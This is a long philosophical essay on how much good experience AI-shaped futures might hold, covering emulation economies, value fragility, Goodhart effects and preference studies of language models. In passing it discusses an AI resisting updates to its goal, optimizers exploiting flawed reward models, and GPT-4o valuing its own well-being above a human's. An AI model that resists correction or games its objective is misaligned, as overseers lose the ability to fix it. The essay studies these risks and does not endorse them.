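Bostrom discussed futures shaped by competition in a 2004 paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, and again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* calls a future evolutionary if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming is the historical example. It produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers came to outnumber hunter-gatherers and displaced them, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed.

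Digital minds could go through a similar process much faster, because they would be easy to copy and modify. Assadi suggests that the most successful ones might concentrate better, care more about their work, and feel either more joy in doing it or more fear of doing it badly. Minds driven by fear would be just as competitive as minds driven by joy if they got the same amount done.

In a section of *Superintelligence* called *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom considers which of these is more likely for emulations, which are detailed computer copies of human brains. He warns against asking how we would feel if we had to work constantly and never saw our loved ones again, because owners could adjust an emulation's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. Owners who wanted the highest return on their investment would choose whichever mood was most productive.

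There is some reason to hope that these workers' lives would be pleasant. In worldwide surveys, people rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, so perhaps a mind works best when it is fairly cheerful. But as Bostrom points out, a mood that suited hunter-gatherers on the savanna may not suit modified minds in a virtual office. Our ancestors may have evolved to be cheerful because cheerfulness showed others that they were healthy and doing well, which made them popular. An employer who could inspect a worker's mind directly wouldn't need that signal. Happy workers might also daydream more, and an anxious worker who thought only about avoiding mistakes might get more done.

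Bostrom describes a bad and a good outcome for these workers and predicts neither. At worst, work might feel like running up a steep treadmill for the next 49 years, with no break until death. At best, joyful eagerness might turn out to be the most productive state, and the workers could have offices in mountaintop palaces, since virtual scenery is cheap. Play, art and friendship would also last only if they raised output. Friendship might, because friends make a better team, but an hour of music that didn't make anyone more productive would waste expensive hardware.

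The economist Robin Hanson describes such an economy in much more detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). His emulations, or "ems", live mostly in virtual reality and spend most of their time working, because their wages are barely enough to live on. Most are temporary copies that exist for one short task. Hanson doesn't think their lives have to be miserable. In a passage quoted in an Econlib review (2016), he writes that even poor ems need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain or sickness, and notes that almost all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago. The reviewer thinks Hanson greatly overstates the ems' quality of life, and doubts that parents would be comforted to hear that their child will share the fate of almost every animal that ever lived.

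Hanson's point answers the worry that poverty must mean pain. But a life without pain can be worth living and still be far from good, as in Parfit's Drab Eternity of muzak and potatoes. Hanson says in the chapter *Choices* that how we judge the ems' world depends on the criteria we use. He cites a study in which people judging possible futures for the year 2050 cared most about how warm and moral future people would be, and very little about pleasure or wealth. By that standard, a society of kind and honest ems might do well however hard its members worked.

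Econlib also published Hanson's ratings of several possible futures, on a scale where 10 is the best case. He gives a 2 to a future in which humans never build any AI and eventually die out naturally. He gives a 5 to reaching the age of ems, and lowers this only to 4.9 if biological humans go extinct a year later. We can't infer much from these ratings about how good he thinks an em's life is, because he gives the em stage a 5 partly for the chance that civilization will continue beyond it.

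Competition might also remove experience altogether. Bostrom suggests that pleasure and pain may not be the best way to motivate an artificial mind, which might do better with an explicit calculation of how much it wants each outcome. If consciousness itself turned out to use resources unnecessarily, later designs would leave it out, even if the first workers were copies of human brains. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a society more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but with nobody there to benefit from it, which he calls "a Disneyland with no children" (discussed in Bradshaw 2019, *How worried should I be about a childless Disneyland?*). Unlike the economy of joyless workers, this society would contain no poor lives, but it would arise for the same reason, because competition had preserved only what was economically useful.

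Assadi thinks that a world government could prevent such a future by banning profitable practices that people disliked. Strong cooperation between the major powers could also prevent it, and so could an advantage for defenders so great that a community could ignore its rivals. Christiano was more hopeful in a 2013 essay, arguing that someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has just as much reason to gather and defend resources as someone who wants only to expand. The altruist can compete as hard as anyone and create the happy people later. So competition would favor patience rather than selfishness, at least among agents good at long-term planning. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of his essay, replies that it is unclear that people with good values would make the future go well even if they gained most of the influence.

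### The argument from aim

The future Christiano hopes for is good because somebody has wanted it all along, and he doubts that a future could be very good otherwise. In a 2018 discussion of which AIs would make good successors to humanity, he imagined an AI that wants certain objects to exist that happen to be conscious and have valuable experiences. He thought this would probably still not produce a morally relevant amount of valuable experience, "because no one is optimizing for it".

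The next year, in comments below Bradshaw's post, Christiano argued that the long-term future depends much more on how the AIs we build this century think about the futures they could bring about than on whether they are conscious. AIs that shared our values but felt nothing would try to work out what is valuable and create it, so they could still fill the universe with good lives. Conscious AIs with other goals would have no particular reason to create conscious, flourishing successors. Another participant objected that an AI might share some of our values and not others. Christiano agreed that alignment comes in degrees, but still thought the degree mattered more than consciousness.

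We sometimes get a lot of something that nobody aims at. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) mentions that hardly anyone in history has tried to make the whole world rich, yet the world has become far richer because people can enrich themselves by trading with others. Flight evolved more than once, unplanned, because it helped animals to reproduce. In both examples, the by-product was closely tied to what was rewarded. If productive minds were always happy, an economy that rewarded productivity would produce happiness in the same way.

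Forethought doubts that the tie is strong enough. People who pursue their own interests have no reason to create additional happy lives that do nothing for them, and they may create digital servants whose lives are poor or even bad. Broadly useful things, such as knowledge, will probably be common in any advanced civilization, but less common than if someone valued them for their own sake. Someone who wants to own as many books as possible will own far more than someone who just finds it useful to be well-read. Some happiness in workers may be useful to an economy, but that gives no reason to produce more than is useful.

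Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, made a similar argument in reply to Barnett in 2024. He expects almost all moral value to come from people or AIs who are trying to create it. He thinks only a tiny fraction of computation will go toward economic production, only part of that will involve minds that matter morally, and those minds will contain much less value than minds designed to have good lives. He also suggested that two agents who both want to maximize good experience, but disagree about which experiences are best, could easily differ by a factor of 100 in how much value they get from the same computation. That figure is a guess, but if it is right, an economy that isn't designed to produce good experience at all could easily do worse.

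An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows how a small share of computation and a low density of value combine. Density here means the amount of good experience per unit of computation, and the best possible density is 1. In one future, 1% of all computation runs workers who enjoy their jobs at a density of 0.01, and nothing else produces any good experience. The total is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

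of the most that could exist. In another future, people devote 10% of computation to lives designed to be as good as possible, which gives

0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

The future in which people deliberately create good lives contains a thousand times as much good experience, even though they use 90% of their computation for other things.

With different numbers, the gap almost disappears. If the workers used 90% of all computation and their most productive mood had a density of 0.1, the total would be 0.09. The density could also be negative, as on Bostrom's treadmill, and then more workers would make the future worse. So Greenblatt needs to be right that work will use little computation or that it will be a poor source of good experience. The claim about experience is easier to defend, because very few possible designs for a good worker will also be among the happiest possible minds. The claim about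 computation is less certain, since competition of the kind Assadi describes could keep nearly every mind at work indefinitely. But that competition would also push owners to remove any happiness that wasn't profitable.

### Would people do any better?

Barnett expects the AIs that control resources to spend them on satisfying their own preferences, as people do, which could include giving themselves very good experiences. His case therefore doesn't depend on AIs being happy in their work. He argues that, to a utilitarian, an AI's pleasure is worth the same whether the AI produces it selfishly or another AI produces it out of kindness, so Greenblatt can't dismiss everything that isn't altruism as negligible.

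Barnett also doubts that humans would have much better goals than AIs. Few people are total utilitarians, who want as much well-being in the universe as possible. Apart from having children, people mostly create conscious creatures to use them, for instance for meat. Many also want to keep nature as it is, which would rule out building data centers for happy minds on protected land. If humans stayed in control of AI, Barnett expects them to spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families. Whether the AIs that served them were conscious would depend on which kind was cheapest, and much the same would be true if misaligned AIs were in charge. He therefore sees no strong reason to think that a future under human control would contain more happiness, and says that it could contain less.

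Greenblatt replies that if humans and AIs are both mostly selfish, their selfishness makes no difference to the comparison, which depends on how much the altruists on each side would do. He thinks a small group could do a lot through trade. If altruists who want to create good lives owned 10% of all resources and people who mainly want status owned the rest, the status-seekers might compete over land on Earth or the most impressive stars and sell their computation cheaply to the altruists. Forethought describes a similar deal in which people with ordinary moral views get the whole Milky Way, total utilitarians get all the other reachable galaxies, and both groups end up with nearly everything they want.

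These deals work only if the parties want different things. Forethought thinks they would achieve much less among groups that value each extra galaxy as much as the last. A person might want more galaxies just to own them, or to build larger works of art than a rival. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't sell anything it could make into paperclips.

Greenblatt and Forethought also disagree about how generous very rich people are. Greenblatt says the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they claim is altruism, and guesses these fractions will grow. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which is 6% of the $800 billion they would earn from a 5% return on their wealth of about $16 trillion. A utilitarian would probably approve of only some of this giving. Still, if the density of value varies as much as Greenblatt thinks, a small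 share might be enough. In the illustrative calculation, using 6% of computation for the best possible lives would still produce 600 times as much good as the contented workers.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended human control in the same discussion with a toy model. Suppose there are a million different values that someone with human moral concepts could have, and Shah's own values are one of them. Humanity has 1,000 of the million, including Shah's, and an AI aligned with humanity gives them equal weight, so Shah's values get a weight of 1/1,000. A misaligned AI has some other number of values, S, drawn at random from the million. The chance that they include Shah's is S/1,000,000, and if they do, Shah's values get a weight of 1/S. Their expected weight is therefore

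(S/1,000,000) × (1/S) = 1/1,000,000.

This is a thousand times less than under the aligned AI, and it doesn't depend on how many values the misaligned AI has. The same reasoning applies to utilitarianism and to any other view that some humans already hold.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a misaligned AI's values are drawn at random from the whole million. Barnett expects AIs that learn from human writing to have values fairly similar to ours. Suppose a misaligned AI has 1,000 values, half drawn at random from humanity's 1,000 and half from elsewhere. Shah's values then have a 50% chance of being included and an expected weight of 1/2,000, half their weight under human control. Shah meant the model only to show why replacing your values with a new draw looks bad when everything else is equal, and accepts that the actual loss depends on how closely the old and new values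 are related.

Barnett answers that each new human generation is also a kind of new draw of values. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago, so human values can change a lot, yet few people worry as much about their descendants' values as about an AI's. Shah worries a little about future generations, but expects to have much more in common with them than with a misaligned AI.

They also disagree about why some people are utilitarians. Barnett thinks that wanting to create lots of good experiences is a simple idea that many kinds of conscious minds might come up with, much as many civilizations might build pyramids. Humans aren't especially devoted to it, so he sees no reason to expect AIs to be less devoted. Shah thinks simplicity is only part of the explanation, and that humans' empathy and ability to feel pleasure and pain also matter. Barnett replies that AIs will probably feel pleasure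 and pain too.

### What the AIs would want

A mind that feels pleasure doesn't necessarily try to get more of it. Greenblatt guesses that AIs trained by current methods will probably care about what happens in the world and not about their own experiences. Barnett thinks AIs could be more like humans and other animals, who pursue many of their goals because success feels good. This difference explains much of their disagreement about how much happiness a misaligned future would contain.

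If Barnett is right, the AIs in charge would have their own welfare as a goal. An AI that wanted to feel good and could redesign its own mind might reach a very high density of good experience. Greenblatt objects that selfish agents have little reason to create more minds. There are only about 10 billion humans, for example, and he thinks they are probably very inefficient at producing moral value. But as Forethought notes, a selfish person might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. A selfish AI with that preference would fill its galaxies with happy copies of itself, although this would be much less valuable if identical copies add little.

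If Greenblatt is right, AIs would keep themselves and their workers happy only while it helped them get results. A hedonist should then expect a future with little value, though a desire theorist need not. A commenter on *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI* also finds it plausible that many AI minds will care mainly about things outside themselves. The commenter adds that counting only their preferences about their own experiences looks rather arbitrary, since people also care about things like their children's welfare.

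Greenblatt's guess has some support, because developers train AIs by rewarding what they do, without checking whether they enjoy it. But natural selection also selected our ancestors for what they did rather than how they felt, and it still produced creatures who want pleasure for its own sake, because it used pleasure to guide their behavior. Training might do something similar if an AI's error signals can feel good or bad and the AI comes to care about those feelings.

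Even workers who wanted to be happy would benefit from that desire only if they had some control over their own minds. In Bostrom's economy, the owners choose the workers' moods, and an owner who found a worker's desire for a better life distracting could remove it. Bostrom sees great value in making sure that somebody could step in if such an economy started to go badly wrong, and perhaps in giving the workers a way to end their lives if those lives became permanently worse than nothing.

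## A future built on a slightly wrong definition of happiness

In Bostrom's economy, workers are happy only if their happiness is profitable. Suppose instead that a powerful AI wants conscious minds to have good experiences and devotes every galaxy it can reach to that aim, but its definition of a good experience is slightly wrong. If Christiano is correct that a very good future needs somebody to aim at it, this future should have a better chance than most of being one.

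Yudkowsky expects a future built on a slightly wrong definition of happiness to be almost worthless. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he imagines an exact, 1,000-byte specification of "worthwhile happiness". He thinks that as the specification mutates, the value of what the AI creates "falls off rapidly".

Some small errors in a definition of happiness would obviously be disastrous. If the definition subtracts pain from pleasure, changing the minus sign to a plus makes the AI promote pain as much as pleasure. Other errors would hardly matter, such as moving a threshold from 0.50 to 0.51. Yudkowsky needs a reason to think that small errors are usually disastrous.

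### Fragile values and divergent reflection

In 2024 Carlsmith put the claim in a general form. Suppose two agents differ slightly in their values on reflection, the values they would endorse after learning and thinking much more. According to value fragility, we should expect a future optimized very hard for one agent's values to be worth little by the other's. If we would see little value in an AI's ideal future, the AI would usually see little in ours.

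Carlsmith separates this from the claim that two minds with slightly different desires and convictions will still disagree somewhat after they have thought everything through. Either claim could be true without the other. Perhaps a wide range of minds would converge on the same values, but any mind just outside that range would build something we found worthless. Or perhaps every mind would end up with slightly different values, but each would be happy enough with the futures the others built. Both claims must be true before you should expect to dislike the future a slightly different mind would build.

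An AI with a fixed definition of happiness might never reflect on it, so Carlsmith suggests another version of value fragility that leaves out reflection and compares two value systems.

### Adding and multiplying

How much value a small error destroys depends partly on how the features of a good life combine. As in the earlier example of twenty goods, leaving one out completely removes little of a future's value if that value is the average of the goods, but all of it if it is their product. Multiplying also turns modest shortfalls in many features into a large loss. Suppose worthwhile happiness has ten features, such as being pleasant, varied and connected to something real, and an AI with a slightly wrong definition produces happiness that scores 0.8 out of 1 on each. The average is 0.8, but the product is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Very small shortfalls are less serious, since ten features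 at 0.99 multiply to about 0.90.

Nobody has shown that the features of a good life multiply together. The students who thought Boris would be better off in an experience machine evidently didn't think that losing contact with reality would make his life worthless. Some features might multiply while others add. For example, a life with no pleasant experience may be worth little to the person living it, while a life without music only lacks one good thing.

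The arithmetic also doesn't explain why an AI that aimed at happiness would let a feature fall to zero. That depends on what a powerful agent does with features that aren't part of its goal.

### Features that the goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) answer this question with a simple model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot does all the work, but its goal includes only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so lowering any attribute makes it possible to raise another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot keeps improving the world, as measured by its goal, for as long as it can.

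They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase something in its goal, and get a higher score, so it wouldn't have settled yet. The happiness maximizer that Arbital describes behaves this way when it drops freedom once it has a more efficient way to produce happiness.

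This need not be terrible, because the minimum may be tolerable. A further theorem shows that there is no limit to how badly off the person can end up if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one neglected attribute can fall low enough.

One example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and they value an outcome by the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and on space in the interface. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and quality in the system's goal. The sum of all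 four improves at first, then levels off and falls as the system sacrifices more and more diversity and well-being.

How far total value falls depends on how low each attribute can go. Suppose that no attribute can go below zero. The best possible total is 20, with every attribute at 5. A system that maximizes only revenue plus quality will raise each of them to about 7.07 and let the other two fall to zero. The total is then about 14.1, or 71% of the best possible, even though the system ignores half of what its designers want. For the outcome to be worthless, the neglected attributes would have to fall well below zero, or total value would have to be the product of the four attributes instead of their sum.

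The same reasoning applies to an AI whose only goal is to create as much consciousness as possible. Suppose a bare conscious mind needs c units of energy, and making its life good takes another q. With E units in total, the AI can run E/(c + q) minds, which is largest when q is zero. If a bare mind needs 1 unit and a mind with a good life needs 100 in total, the AI will run a hundred bare minds in place of each good life.

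The AI would more likely create an enormous number of minds that feel almost nothing than minds in agony. Taken literally, the model implies the worse outcome, in which the AI makes its minds as miserable as possible, because pleasantness is one of the attributes it neglects and lowering a neglected attribute always saves resources. But agony probably takes no fewer resources to produce than dull, flat experience, so an AI that only counts minds has no reason to produce it. Someone who agrees with Nagel that bare experience is good in itself will find some value in minds that feel almost nothing, and others will find none.

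The model's assumption that every attribute uses up resources also rules out useful by-products. If consciousness always came with cheerfulness, the AI would save no resources by trying to make minds less cheerful, and it would fill the universe with cheerful minds by accident. Good experience must therefore use more resources than bare experience for the theorem to support the argument that consciousness is not enough. That seems likely for friendship and knowledge, which take time and memory, but we know too little about consciousness to be sure about simple pleasure.

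The model also concerns goals that omit something altogether, and weighting the attributes slightly wrong may do much less harm. Suppose the recommendation system's goal includes all four attributes but weights them 1.2, 1, 1 and 0.8, when the weights should be equal. The system will produce a total of about 19.8 out of a possible 20, so errors of up to 20% in the weights reduce the value by about 1%.

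This good result depends on the limit on squares, under which each additional unit of an attribute uses up more of the limit than the last. If the attributes instead shared a fixed total of 20, the system would put all of it into the attribute with the largest weight. That outcome is still worth 20 to someone who adds up the attributes, but nothing to someone who multiplies them. A small error can therefore destroy all value even when the goal includes every feature, but only if the features multiply and the AI has no reason to spread its resources among them.

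### Why a top score can mean nothing

A definition can be wrong in messier ways than omitting a feature or giving it the wrong weight. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target. In the version most relevant here, extremal Goodhart, Carlsmith explains that a slightly wrong measure may follow true value closely in a limited range of cases but not in the much larger range that a powerful AI can search. A high score would then be unrelated to true value, and we should expect the winning option to be about as good as a random arrangement of all the matter in reach, which would contain nobody.

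Carlsmith does not consider this an airtight argument, because it doesn't explain when or why the measure would lose touch with true value. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, provide part of the explanation. They treat the score U that a measure gives an option as the sum of its true value V and an error X:

U = V + X.

They then consider only the options that score above a threshold, and ask how the average true value of these options changes as the threshold rises.

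The answer depends largely on how often very large errors occur. A distribution has light tails if extreme values become rare very quickly, as with people's heights, and heavy tails if they stay fairly common, as with people's wealth.

Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Options that score 10 then have an average true value of 5, and options that score 100 have an average true value of 50. If the errors are typically twice as large, the true value averages only a fifth of the score, but it still rises as the score does. An AI that searched harder would therefore find better options on average, even though its measure was quite inaccurate.

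Now suppose that true value follows the same bell curve but the errors have heavy tails, so that the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. An error above 100 then occurs once in a million options, while a true value above 100 occurs less than once in 10²⁰⁰⁰. Almost every option that scores above 100 therefore does so because of a huge error. The average true value of these options is only about 0.03, compared with about 0.3 for options that score above 10, so a more demanding search produces a worse result.

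Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results. If the errors are independent of true value and have light enough tails, and true value has no upper limit, then a high enough threshold brings as much true value as you like. If the errors have heavy tails and true value has much lighter ones, then as the threshold rises, choosing by score eventually becomes no better than not choosing. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, though it predicts an empty future more than a horrible one.

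A definition of happiness would have heavy-tailed errors if it gave enormous scores to some things that aren't happy. Suppose it counts signals of delight per second. A mind that is really enjoying itself can produce a limited number, but a chip that only repeats the signal might produce a billion times as many. An AI that searched widely enough would find the chip and fill its galaxies with copies.

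Light-tailed errors can still cause this if they depend on true value. In one of the paper's examples, the measure is wrong only about ordinary options, whose true value is between −1 and 1. These errors have light tails and average out to zero. Yet almost every option with an extremely high score is ordinary, because error can raise only the scores of ordinary options.

The evidence from real systems is mixed. Companies train language models partly with reward models, which learn from human judgments to score a model's answers. Kwa and colleagues tested two fairly small, openly available reward models on tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. The scores mostly seemed to have light tails, which suggests the errors do too. A search for high-scoring texts found some that scored only about 2 points above the average, and a language model would almost never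 write them.

However, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that training a model too hard against a small reward model eventually makes its answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the reward model's errors are not independent of the answers' quality, since answers that exploit its mistakes may also have features that people dislike. Something similar could happen with a learned definition of happiness, even if it never made an enormous mistake.

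### How wrong is slightly wrong?

The AI researcher Alex Turner thinks that people who ask whether value is fragile often don't specify what it is fragile to. Turner treats fragility as a kind of sensitivity: how much worse the outcome gets when we change one part of a process that steers the future. That depends on which part we change and on how the rest of the process works. Changing the goal of a machine that always takes the highest-scoring option, for instance, is very different from changing some of the examples a machine learns from.

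Errors in the definition provably do little harm if they are small for every possible future. Turner mentions a result for agents that collect rewards step by step, and a simpler version shows how it works. Suppose the definition scores every possible future within ε of its true value. The best future then scores at most ε below its true value. The AI's choice scores at least as high, and its true value is at most ε below its score. So the AI's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best future. If futures range from 0 to 100 and the definition is never wrong by more than 1, the AI will create a future within 2 points of the best, however hard it searches.

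A definition that ruins the future must therefore be badly wrong about at least one future that the AI can reach, even if it is right about every case that people have thought to check. Yudkowsky's mutated specification could be wrong in this way, because a definition that differs from the right one by a single byte may still score some futures very differently.

John Wentworth made a related point in an online discussion of fragility. Two definitions that seem nearly identical to us may be far apart in the terms an AI uses to represent the world, and we don't know how to measure the distance that matters. Wentworth also suggested looking at how value changes around the best possible future. It may fall steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. For example, suppose the value of a future is 100 − 50x² − 0.01y², which is highest when x and y are both zero. An error of 1 in x lowers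 the value by 50, while an error of 1 in y lowers it by only 0.01. Removing all novelty from the future might be like an error in x, and giving its inhabitants slightly different tastes in music might be like an error in y.

### Definitions that an AI learns

Katja Grace argued in 2019 that the usual examples, in which somebody writes down what makes a future good and forgets boredom or consciousness, make the problem look harder than it is. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A better effort is easy to imagine, such as a hundred people working on the description for a hundred years. A machine that learned from examples of human flourishing might do better still, since machines that learn from photographs produce much better faces than people can by writing down rules. Grace accepts that a learned definition would still be somewhat wrong. Even so, it might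 lead to a future we would recognize as a wonderful utopia, though not the best one.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky gave a reason to distrust learned definitions. However many photographs of smiles an AI has seen, a vast number of concepts fit all of them but differ on the next one. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, and a concept can include or exclude each of them. Each labeled picture rules out half of the remaining concepts, so even a million labels leave an unimaginable number. But the concept a system learns is not a random pick from those that fit. The success of face generators shows that learning systems often extend a concept to new cases much as people do.

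The comparison with faces came up again after Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, listed gaps in the standard argument for AI risk. Soares replied, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". A face generator is built to produce typical faces. If you instead search for the image that a face detector scores highest, you tend to get something grotesque, because the detector was trained to recognize real faces, not to judge every possible pattern of pixels. Soares thinks an AI with a goal would search in the same way for the future that scores highest under its definition of a good one.

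Critics of this reply pointed out that image generators draw from the range of faces they have learned, rather than searching for the most facelike image. The most probable face in that range looks normal. An AI could similarly draw from plausible plans and favor those that seem good. Another participant doubted that any agent tries to maximize the response of its own concepts. People, for example, don't look for the friend who would most strongly trigger their concept of a friend.

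This seems right about how an AI could use a learned definition. But a system that stays close to familiar examples will produce only things that resemble them. A defender of Soares predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces, and then steered toward faces, would produce nightmarish ones or fail altogether. A future much better than the present would be about as unfamiliar to an AI planning it as faces would be to that generator. The AI would have to choose between modestly improving on what it knows and searching among unfamiliar futures, where its definition might be badly wrong.

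Others in the discussion thought the comparison missed the point. In their view, any superintelligent AI would learn what people mean by happiness, just as it would learn chemistry, but it might still not care about happiness in that sense. So an accurate concept of happiness would be reassuring only if the AI's developers had managed to make that concept its goal.

### Does the AI have to search so hard?

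Carlsmith suspects that fragility depends on extreme optimization, at least when the two sets of values are similar. Even a paperclip maximizer that optimized only mildly would create little that people value, because paperclips are nothing like happiness. Carlsmith contrasts this with an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of all three. In familiar situations it would mostly act as we would like, and only an unusually wide search would turn up options where its odd ideas made a big difference.

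One way to limit the search is to choose at random from the highest-scoring 1% of plans instead of taking the top one. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million meets the AI's definition of happiness without producing real happiness. Even if all of these plans score in the top 1%, the AI will choose one of them only once in 10,000 times on average. An AI that always took the highest-scoring plan might choose one every time. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several papers on limiting optimization to reduce the harm from wrong objectives. The drawback of choosing at random is that the AI will usually pick a plan that is only fairly good, and an ordinary list of plans may not include any that lead to a wonderful future.

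People could also correct the definition as they went along. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person updates its goal. The person puts the attributes that currently matter most into the goal and replaces them as conditions change. The world then keeps improving until the most important attributes all matter equally. But if the robot can waste resources, it could destroy much of something valuable for a tiny gain, and the only way to be sure of avoiding a loss is to switch it off immediately.

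The robot could also keep every attribute outside its goal unchanged. Combining this rule with regular updates leads to the best possible outcome in the model. In practice, an AI would have to hold a huge number of things constant without a list of them, and keeping things as they are is a strange instruction for an AI meant to create new minds. Updating the goal also works only while the robot lets people do it. An AI that wants happiness as it currently defines it has a reason to resist a new definition, because the change would lead to less of what it wants now.

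Grace thinks the outcome depends on whether people can correct AIs faster than the AIs gain influence. This is an empirical question that the mathematics of fragility doesn't settle. Yudkowsky's mutated specification is frightening mainly because he imagines it taking control all at once and never changing.

### Are people paperclippers to one another?

The argument from extremal Goodhart sets no minimum on the difference in values that could ruin the future. Carlsmith points out that it should therefore apply to differences between people. Suppose two utilitarians both want to fill the universe with pleasure but disagree slightly about which pleasure is best, so one wants "hedonium-1" and the other "hedonium-2". If value really falls rapidly as the definition changes, each will regard the other's ideal universe as little better than one full of paperclips.

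Some human views do diverge this sharply. Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness against suffering, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, agree about most ordinary moral choices. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it to be empty. Carlsmith extends the reasoning by imagining someone who trusts nobody else with the future, and then stops trusting their own later self, because reading a book or falling in love might slightly change their values.

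Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion and thinks a great many people would create futures far better than paperclips. If he is right, the argument from extremal Goodhart must fail for at least some small differences in values. It could still succeed for the differences between people and AIs, which are larger than those between people, who have similar bodies, brains and upbringings. But its defenders would then have to say how much difference is too much, and nobody has worked that out.

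Alternatively, we could accept that most people's values would lead to a terrible world if optimized to the extreme, and conclude that nobody should have the power to do that. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this view. People with different values live together fairly well, partly because laws and rivals stop any one of them from remaking the world. A reader of Carlsmith's essay adds that population growth creates people whose values differ from ours, yet few of us would be better off in a world of 800 million people than one of 8 billion.

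But a balance of power wouldn't necessarily make the future good. If many AIs divided up the galaxies and each used its own slightly wrong definition of happiness, they might fill every region with worthless hedonium. Carlsmith compares this to a universe that contains staples and thumbtacks as well as paperclips. Things might go better if the AIs had to agree on a single plan. A chip that met one definition without being happy might not meet the others, so the AIs using those definitions would have no reason to accept it. But this would help only if the definitions had different flaws, and AIs that learned from the same data might well share the same ones.

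Carlsmith argues that an AI could value many different things, in intricate combinations, without valuing anything that we do. He is responding to the hope that an AI would at least have complicated values, as humans do, and would therefore create something more interesting than paperclips. Yudkowsky's specification of worthwhile happiness is 1,000 bytes long, but there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible specifications of that length.

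Even an AI that included our kind of happiness among its values might not produce much of it. Suppose it has fifty values and happiness is one of them. If the AI values each extra unit of something less the more of it there is, it might devote about a fiftieth of its resources to happiness. That would produce far more happiness than human history has contained. If extra units never lose value to it, the AI will put all its resources into whichever of the fifty gives it the most value for the resources used, and that probably won't be happiness.

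## Language models left to choose for themselves

The AIs in all these futures are imaginary and want whatever their inventors chose. Researchers can test today's language models by asking them to choose between tasks, or by putting two copies in conversation and counting how often they repeat themselves. These studies provide some evidence about what AIs trained on human writing will want, though none shows that the models are conscious.

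Barnett relies on a claim about what AIs would prefer when he rejects the paperclip picture. Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. Aligned and misaligned AIs would both go through this stage, so Barnett sees little reason to expect the misaligned ones to be much more alien. He expects their preferences to be similar to those implicit in the text, though not identical. Christiano was less hopeful. In a passage Barnett quotes, he says we could just as accurately compare AIs to corporations as to children, and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of some strange version of profit.

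Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives another reason to expect human-like goals. Evolution couldn't make our ancestors want to maximize their genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. A language model learns early in training what people mean by honesty and helpfulness, so later training can build on those concepts. But Barnett and Carlsmith both accept that a model could understand such concepts without caring about them.

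### What the models pick

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They showed each model pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which it preferred. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, with the model preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, below 1% of sets formed a cycle.

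The researchers then gave each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, and modeled the chance that a model would choose x over y as

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. If x is worth 1 more than y on average and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also agreed with each other more, which is what Barnett would expect if they learn from much the same writing.

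Some of the preferences were disturbing. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. These results may exaggerate the model's preferences, because it had to choose one outcome or the other and couldn't say they were equally good. The researchers also assumed that value rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so that going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Under that assumption, a modest but consistent preference for one country can produce a tenfold exchange rate.

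Anthropic tested which tasks Claude Opus 4 prefers and reported the results in the model's system card in May 2025. It gave the model pairs of tasks and told it to do whichever it preferred. Some of the tasks were ways of opting out, such as "Do nothing." Each task had a rating, like a chess player's, that rose when the model picked it and fell when the model passed it over. Of the harmful tasks, 87.2% rated below the average for opting out, compared with 7.9% of the tasks with a positive impact. The model's favorites included designing a whimsical deep-sea creature and writing a guide to building a cheap water filter. It also tended to prefer easier tasks and tasks that let it do whatever it liked.

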